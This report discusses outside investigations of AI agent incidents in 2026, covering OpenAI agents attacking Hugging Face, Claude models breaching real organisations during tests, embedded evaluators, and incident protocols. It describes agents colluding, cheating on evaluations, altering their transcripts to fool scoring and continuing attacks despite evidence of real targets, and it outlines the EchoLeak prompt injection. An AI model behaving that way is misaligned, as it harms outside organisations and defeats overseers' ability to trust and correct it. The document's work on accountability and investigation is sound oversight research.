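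California's definition is broader in one respect, because it does not always require that someone was harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The other categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Most of METR's 44 incidents would probably not qualify, since an agent that cheats on a programming task rarely creates a risk of catastrophe.

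Even a prompt report would have given outside researchers little to study. California keeps the reports confidential and is due to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The laws create a duty to notify the authorities, but none gives independent researchers a right of access to transcripts or the model, which in patient-data terms would be a legal gateway for research.

### What companies had promised

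Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

One criterion was whether a company had defined procedures for escalating incidents. The median score was 25%.

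| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 75% | Nvidia |
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | OpenAI, Amazon, Magic |
| 10% | Meta |
| 0% | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver, Cohere |

Nvidia scored highest partly because it promised regular safety drills, like the rehearsal that exposed faults in the British steroid trial. Anthropic promised to develop procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access, but its framework did not set them out. xAI gave more detail but left each step to its own discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' plans for reducing risk generally also often included commitments to develop measures later instead of specifying them in advance.

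All twelve companies scored zero on another criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Four of them went beyond their written commitments a few months later by giving up editorial control in METR's study. But that promise covered only one project, so it would not oblige them to allow independent reporting after an embarrassing incident.

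These scores measure published documents, and a company may have good procedures it keeps private. They also depend on which documents the reviewers read. Sidhu and colleagues credit Microsoft with an incident response plan that provides for crisis managers and forensic investigators, although Stelling and colleagues gave its framework zero. Sidhu and colleagues found a dedicated system for responding to incidents in about half of the policies they examined, and report that OpenAI and Cohere mention incident plans without giving operational details.

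Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of a monitoring system could help an attacker evade it, and competitors could exploit information about training. But Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, argues that the companies' public safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that scientists outside the companies lack the information to take part effectively in debates about safety standards. Her argument is strongest for past incidents, because a company can often remove sensitive details and still explain what its agent did.

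### What was ready in June 2026

The prerequisites for a fast medical study have rough equivalents in an AI investigation.

| Prerequisite | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | General questions about agents' abilities, motives and safeguards | An agreed list for a particular incident |
| Protocol | Methods for testing models and grading misbehaviour | A complete plan for an outside investigation |
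| Activation trigger | Legal definitions of reportable incidents | An event that would start an outside investigation |
| Legal permission | Duties to report to governments | A right for researchers to obtain records |
| Contracts | Agreements for model tests and METR's pilot | Published terms for access after an incident |
| Records | Companies' own logs | Common rules on what to keep and for how long |
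| Staff | Small teams at METR and government institutes | Reserve staff for a long investigation |
| Software | Hawk, METR's open-source platform for large-scale tests | Tools already connected to each company's records |
| Money | Donations, and free model use from companies | A fund reserved for investigations |

METR had also prepared to handle secrets. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and the use of code names for unreleased models, so a company could share sensitive material without waiting for METR to design a security policy.

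The most serious gaps were in the contracts and records. After the July incident, METR said that a thorough investigation would need the models involved, complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. No outside evaluator could obtain these without the company's consent, so in June 2026 the speed of any investigation depended largely on the company's willingness to cooperate. A willing company could grant access within days, whereas negotiations over data sharing took most of a year in the Canadian influenza study of 2009.

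## How outsiders investigated the AI agent incidents of summer 2026

During an internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what its agents had done, though no law gave them a right to the records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, an AI safety organisation, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, joined them on contract. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

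### Six weeks from the attack to the report

The agents came from evaluation runs that OpenAI began launching on 7 July. OpenAI was already investigating earlier activity by its agents that had caused an outage on 4 July, and it had paused some evaluations, then let them restart. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

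On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood, and the investigators started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August. The investigators published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its report.

The investigation began 16 days after the attack ended and took four weeks, which was quick for a study with no contract in place. It helped that OpenAI was willing to cooperate, that its systems had already stored the transcripts, and that METR had published a list of questions for such investigations the day before the agreement.

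### What the agreement allowed

The investigators could try to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they for internal testing or for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the evaluation contribute?

METR answered yes to the last question, which OpenAI had requested. The evaluation designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks could not be completed in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

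OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It chose the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place that day. OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and that they compromised its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report before publication. The private version quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it reports no important removals beyond those noted in the text. This protection is useful because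 readers at least know where evidence is missing.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records, or roughly $300 per transcript. An investigator with its own fund could have paid for this, but METR also needed OpenAI's help to use the models quickly enough. OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. It also had to turn off safety filters that at first interfered with the analysis, because the transcripts were full of material about hacking. A rehearsal could have revealed the problem with the filters.

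### What each visit changed

The investigators had two main sources: transcripts of individual agents' runs, and a copy of the messages that agents had left for one another.

| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then some 200 more; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time | The rough timing of events, the main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
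| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Who wrote and read which messages, how joint projects developed, and that agents had altered some records |

OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Researchers could use this sample to study how attackers behaved, but not to estimate what share of agents took part, because the search was less likely to pick up agents that stayed out of the attack. Similarly, a medical study that enrolled only the sickest patients could not estimate what share of infections are severe.

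The investigators tested how much was missing from their set of transcripts by trying to trace a random sample of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three to a transcript in the set, which is compatible with a true share of about 7% to 45%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25%. It put the set's coverage at roughly 30%, after allowing for agents that the search had missed.

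This check helped the investigators get better evidence. On 3 August they had proposed collecting a broader set of records, but OpenAI said that assembling it would take too long, and they agreed to continue with what they had. On 12 August, after OpenAI's own test confirmed the gap, the company offered a fuller set. It chose these transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had joined the attack.

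The investigators repeated their test on the new set. They found the author of 99 out of 100 messages, and for 93 they also found the exact action that sent the message. METR concludes that the agents in its final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 95%, but the result is still a large improvement on 30%.

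With these records, the investigators could report that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and some 700 of them had joined the attack. They also corrected earlier mistakes. For example, they had thought a word that appeared often in the messages was the name of a project phase, but it was an agent's name.

### Missing and altered records

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, so that even its own researchers could not use it. This may have been a sensible security measure, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model under changed conditions. They had to infer why the agents acted as they did from what the agents did and wrote.

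Some of the evidence from before the attack was gone too. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that held an older set of agents' messages while fixing the earlier security problem, which erased the messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. For the ten days from 26 June, they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps. OpenAI had good reason to fix the system quickly, but it could have copied the messages first.

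The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The reconstructed times were accurate enough to show how the attack developed over several days, but less reliable for the order of events close together. In one case, an agent appeared to have altered its records before the message board existed. The investigators thought that either the reconstructed time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the agent had not altered anything.

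Agents had altered at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The changes investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scoring rather than people. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed some known cases. Skilful alterations would also be harder to find, so finding no serious cases is only moderately reassuring.

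The copy of the messages has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw only failed attempts to do so, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. An earlier copy would have removed most of the doubt about whether agents had changed the messages.

### AI models as research assistants

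Three people could not have read all the evidence themselves. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, which is plausible because many ran to several million, the whole set would be about 2 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person working full time would need about 65 years to read it.

The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was studying. For example, it described one deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attempt was malicious.

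METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators, though they did not notice it doing so. A model from another developer would have provided a partly independent check, but using one might have meant giving OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

Some findings depend more on the model's judgement than others. A text search identified the agents that had used the message board, so the figure of 1,200 is fairly reliable. The figure of 700 attackers is less reliable because it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of their behaviour. The findings about motives are weaker still. The model labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as wanting information about how OpenAI would score the evaluation, but the investigators had no time to examine those labels closely.

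### Was the investigation too narrow?

METR's own published questions are a good standard for judging the scope. The agreement left out three of them: whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. Readers of the report can learn a lot about what the agents did, but little about whether OpenAI should have prevented it or whether its next model is likely to behave the same way.

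The original schedule was also too short. After two days, the investigators had a partial draft and no firm conclusions, and they did not discover the altered transcripts until the third visit. The extra time depended on OpenAI's goodwill. A less cooperative company could have held the investigators to the original schedule and published its own account alongside a much weaker report from them.

The investigators nevertheless call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still in progress, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and made nine researchers available for questions. It also responded to criticism of the evidence by supplying more. The investigators worried that if they treated a cooperative company harshly, other companies would not invite outsiders after a serious incident. METR admits that this concern affected some drafting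 and redaction decisions, but stands by its conclusions.

The weight of this argument depends on how many fewer invitations companies would make under stricter terms. If they would invite outsiders after half of all serious incidents on terms like OpenAI's, but after only one in ten on stricter terms, each strict investigation would have to be five times as useful to make up for the difference. Nobody knows the real proportions. The argument is reasonable for a first voluntary investigation, which might easily not have happened. It is weaker as a basis for permanent policy, because investigators who always need the next invitation have a lasting reason to be gentle.

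### Anthropic searches its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and within a day had found three incidents. In each, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test that should have had no internet connection. On 27 July Anthropic told two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, but it could not immediately reach the third. It published its account on 30 July.

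Anthropic could work this fast because the records already existed, much as they had for OpenSAFELY's researchers in 2020. But its quick search missed a set of runs, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, before METR had reported anything. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes.

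Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is good evidence that Anthropic missed few obvious cases, but a company that checks a model's behaviour with that same model faces the same difficulty METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

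### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values or judgement. A faulty set-up had given the models internet access, and their written reasoning suggested they thought the real systems were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

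Anthropic changed its view partly because its researchers still had the models. They restarted runs from particular points, edited the evidence and watched what happened. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it had acted recklessly.

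Reruns also undermined a more encouraging finding. In July Anthropic had reported that its newest model stopped attacking after identifying its target as real. In September the company reported that the same model continued in most reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. A single run is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. If a model continues in 70% of runs, an investigator who sees only one run has a 30% chance of seeing it stop.

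This experience is a reason to be cautious about METR's account of the OpenAI agents' motives, because the investigators could not rerun the main model. They could compare hundreds of agents, and the messages and actions often supported the written reasoning, so their evidence is stronger than Anthropic's was in July. But it cannot show which changes in the agents' situation would have made the agents stop.

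### METR's inquiry into Anthropic

On 30 July Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described the review as planned. The two organisations had signed an agreement by 9 September.

| | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Company's disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |
| Agreement | 29 July | Between 31 August and 9 September |
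| Time allowed | Two days at first, six in the end | Eight weeks, with a possible extension |
| Transcripts | Almost entirely from 7–13 July | Also from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Interviews with nine researchers | Employees free to share confidential information |
| Published METR report | 26 August | None apparent by early December |

Anthropic's terms were much more generous, and it said it would give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but the terms took longer to arrange. Two cases are too few to show that broader access always takes longer to negotiate. Some of that time was also useful, because Anthropic was already collecting transcripts in August.

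The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, could report another incident that summer without negotiating with a company for its first look at the evidence, because it had run the tests itself. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in 43 tests, and in nine of them the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August. A deeper examination took until 23 October, when Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report on the institute's website.

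If METR's eight weeks at Anthropic began when the agreement was signed, they ended by 4 November. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR may have extended its inquiry, and a slower report could well be more reliable than the one on OpenAI. Until METR publishes its findings, the public has to rely on Anthropic's explanation of the incidents, which has already changed once.

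## Standing access for evaluators inside AI companies, autumn 2026

After the summer's incidents, METR had to agree terms with each company before it could start work, which took more than a month at Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed arranging access in advance (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Under his proposal, every frontier AI company would give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. An outside researcher who works inside a company under such an agreement is called an embedded evaluator.

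Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called employee-like access "a great idea" on 12 September. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments include working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump described the commitments as "morally binding" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

### Why test before a model is finished?

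Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because long before its release a model can start a rogue deployment inside the company or tamper with its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its agents and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

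The attack on Hugging Face supports the first point, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model that a test of a finished product would not have covered. But OpenAI's staff had full access to that model and still did not stop the attack. Access helps only if evaluators have time to look for what employees overlook. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo had an interest in the outcome, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

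Apollo wants evaluators to test a developer's specific safety claims. At OpenAI, it will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting human control, whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal an attempt.

A claim that something has never happened is much easier to refute than to confirm. If evaluators examine *n* randomly chosen runs and find no subversion, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 3/*n*. If they read 3,000 of a million runs and find none, there could still be about 1,000 cases in the million, even if the evaluators would recognise every case they saw.

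Cotra's complaint about vague safety claims applies here too, and she adds that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published on 22 September, address the vagueness. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that each claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Clearer claims should make disagreements about the evidence easier to settle, but they will not supply the missing methods.

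### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four partners: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses their internal workings). The terms for three of the teams compare as follows.

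| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected evaluations, many past transcripts |
| Company's control over reports | May require some redactions, but has no veto | May request removal of confidential information | The same, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
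| Evaluator's protection | May say whether redactions affected its findings | The same | The same |

Apollo is also sending six people. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the other terms. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check who enters its offices, but it could also use this power to keep out a critic.

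Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's managers cannot use redactions to hide a finding from the people who oversee them. This safeguard does less for the public, who will have to trust a committee of OpenAI's own foundation.

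These terms are better than those of a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said the company reviewed and approved its outside assessors' publications, and the sample contract it included made the agreement's own terms confidential. Apollo and Transluce have now published their main terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

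Two remaining restrictions matter a lot for incidents. Transluce could not publish results about an unreleased model like the one behind most of the July attack. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but readers would know only that evidence was missing.

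METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well on tasks, so a badly designed score can teach a model to cheat. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from this run and set its own priorities within it. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

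Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI monitor and correct its training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it provides little independent oversight of OpenAI.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

OpenAI's pilots are too new to judge by their results. The best evidence of what long access can produce is METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. A small team worked on it for 11 weeks between August and October, mostly before the employee-like arrangement began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's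 systems or unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. But its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

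Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions more serious, because outside specialists might have read the evidence differently.

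Redaction had been a much smaller problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its study of four companies, stated that apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redactions were important to its conclusions. Two reports on different subjects are too few to establish a pattern. Still, evaluators with deeper access will see more commercial secrets, so they may understand a company better but be able to publish a smaller share of their evidence.

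Anthropic's reason is more convincing here than it would be after an incident, because competitors would want evidence about what makes AI research faster. A committee of the British Parliament has asked for the full text. If its members, who do not depend on Anthropic for access, could read it in confidence, they could check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, though they would need specialists' help.

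Access let METR correct the public record on one point. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a doubling and it considered a larger speedup plausible. METR used data in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

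Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters even though it is trivial as a measurement. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

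Based on METR's assessment, Cotra concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed to AI, so even a well-informed colleague had to take half of the argument on trust.

### Did OpenAI deliver what Altman promised?

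Several AI safety researchers say that OpenAI's pilots give evaluators far less access than Altman endorsed in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before having a substantive conversation.

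OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and OpenAI has a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. The company says it bases each team's access on what the assessment needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said evaluators would see some of its most sensitive tools and models.

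The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Whether scoped access is enough depends on the task. An evaluator who wants to know if a particular test can detect deception may need only the test, the models and their transcripts. Unexpected problems are harder to find this way, because the company has to know roughly where they are before it can grant access to the right records. The first clue to such problems often comes from casual conversations and internal messages.

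Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily, but he thinks they do not meet Altman's commitment. His position is sensible, since a six-week trial can reveal practical problems before either side commits to more, provided that OpenAI does not treat the trial as the final arrangement.

A dispute over firings has made the promise harder to believe. Two days after signing the White House accord, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They deny sharing anything outside the mandates of their jobs, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell who is right. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators, which no access agreement can fully correct.

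### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

Because terms differ so much, readers need a consistent way to learn what an evaluator could see and say. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for this, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, and plans to report which requests for further access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

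Under Requirement 2.3 of the standard, evaluators must also publish and follow a policy on their own conflicts of interest. Transluce wrote its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to meet this requirement. The policy bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. It also discloses that in 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as unrestricted donations.

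Such disclosure lets readers judge a conflict but does not remove it. An organisation that gets more than a third of its money from the staff of two rival companies might find it awkward to criticise either, even if no donor asks for a favour. Personal ties raise a similar problem. Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough to check Anthropic, citing METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards of financial auditing. But few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them have worked or socialised with the companies' researchers, so a strict rule against such ties could leave almost no one to do the work.

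### The first day of an incident

An embedded team could avoid most of the 16-day delay before METR's investigation at OpenAI, because its members would already have clearance, equipment and accounts. They might also ask the company to copy records, such as the agents' messages that OpenAI lost in July, before engineers replace a faulty system.

Evaluators can start work on the first day of an incident only if their agreement covers incidents and lets them open new records without asking permission each time. Amodei's pledge comes closest because it expressly includes reporting incidents. Apollo could probably start quickly at OpenAI if models tried to subvert controls during internal use, since its scope includes monitoring records and flagged behaviour. METR's first assessment there covers a single training run, and Transluce's covers tests of models after training. If agents escaped from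 another project, either team would probably need OpenAI's permission to investigate.

Evaluators also have to be in place when an incident happens. If an incident is equally likely at any time of year, a six-week pilot has about a 12% chance of covering it and a four-month pilot about 33%. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

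Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after an unwelcome finding. An AI company that ended its agreement would break a public promise and attract suspicion. That deters companies from doing so, but less during a crisis that already threatens their reputation.

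An expelled evaluator might not be allowed to describe what it saw. In one of the sample contracts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidentiality lasted for two years after the company shared the information, and longer for trade secrets. If the new agreements contain a similar clause, the public could learn immediately that an evaluator had left but wait years to find out why. A company running a short pilot can also end an evaluator's access without expelling it, by letting the agreement expire.

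## What a pre-agreed plan for investigating an AI incident contains

An access agreement lets evaluators into a company, but they also need to know what to ask, and the company must have kept the evidence. A dormant protocol for AI incidents would specify in advance which questions to ask and which evidence to keep, much as the British steroid trial specified its drug, dose and possible outcomes. Different proposals contain different parts of such a protocol, and some parts are already in use.

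*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 security leaders and experts. They ranked playbooks for responding to incidents third for cost-effectiveness, though not among the ten most important priorities. They ranked sharing information about incidents second for importance. The rankings cover AI security as a whole, including theft and sabotage by foreign states as well as misbehaving agents.

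### What starts an investigation

According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July 2026 that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. Someone has to decide which incidents are serious enough, and *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends agreeing on reporting thresholds beforehand. Most legal definitions of a reportable incident are too narrow for this purpose because they require actual harm.

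The plan would work better with two thresholds for action than with one. After any confirmed escape, the company would have to stop deleting records and save the model. A more serious incident would also bring in outside investigators. If the alarm turns out to be false, saving records wastes little effort, whereas a full inquiry can occupy staff for weeks. The plan should also let someone outside the company's management activate it, such as an embedded evaluator, because managers have an interest in calling an incident minor.

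Investigators also need a rule for where an incident begins and ends, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. OpenAI chose the period that METR's August inquiry covered, and this excluded the agents' earlier and later activity. A plan could instead have investigators extend the period in both directions until they find no more related activity.

A standard plan can cover the first few hours of an investigation, even though AI incidents vary, because investigators always need the logs, the model version and a list of what the agent was allowed to do. *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* argues that investigators rarely know at the start whether an agent acted on its own, carried out a criminal's instructions or obeyed commands that an attacker had hidden in a web page, so AI Investigations' playbooks do not depend on the answer. ISARIC's planners solved a similar problem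 by defining patients by their illness instead of naming a virus.

A plan agreed with one company doesn't help if nobody knows whose agent was responsible. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five reports from September and October 2026 on agents' activity on the public internet, and in two of them the model and its operator remain unknown.

### Standard questions and possible causes

METR's questions cover what the agents did and why. The table shows what investigators need in order to answer each question and whether the August inquiry at OpenAI covered it.

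| Question | Evidence needed | Covered in August? |
|---|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and under what conditions? | Model versions, instructions, permissions | Yes |
| Which safeguards were active? | Monitoring settings and alerts | Mostly not |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Full transcripts | Yes |
| Did they deceive people or work together? | Transcripts and messages | Yes |
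| Was the incident part of a wider pattern? | Records from other periods | No |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | The model and its test environment | No |
| Did particular training runs strengthen the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Training data and checkpoints | No |
| Would the planned fixes remove the causes? | The original and corrected models | No |

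The August inquiry mostly covered questions that investigators could answer from records of the attack itself. The remaining questions require much broader access. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A plan should therefore commit the company to both, so that it cannot stop after the first report.

To look for causes systematically, investigators can use the framework that Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted from methods for studying human error. It has three categories:

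- System factors are features of the agent itself, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from a particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

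Ezell and colleagues apply these categories to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. The system factor was that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, and the contextual factor was that Copilot could read emails from strangers. The cognitive error is uncertain, as Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These errors call for different fixes, but outsiders cannot tell which occurred without seeing the logs and the model's reasoning.

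The framework is better for generating explanations than for choosing between them. Its categories also overlap, because a badly designed training reward is both part of the system and a poor description of the task.

### Which records to keep
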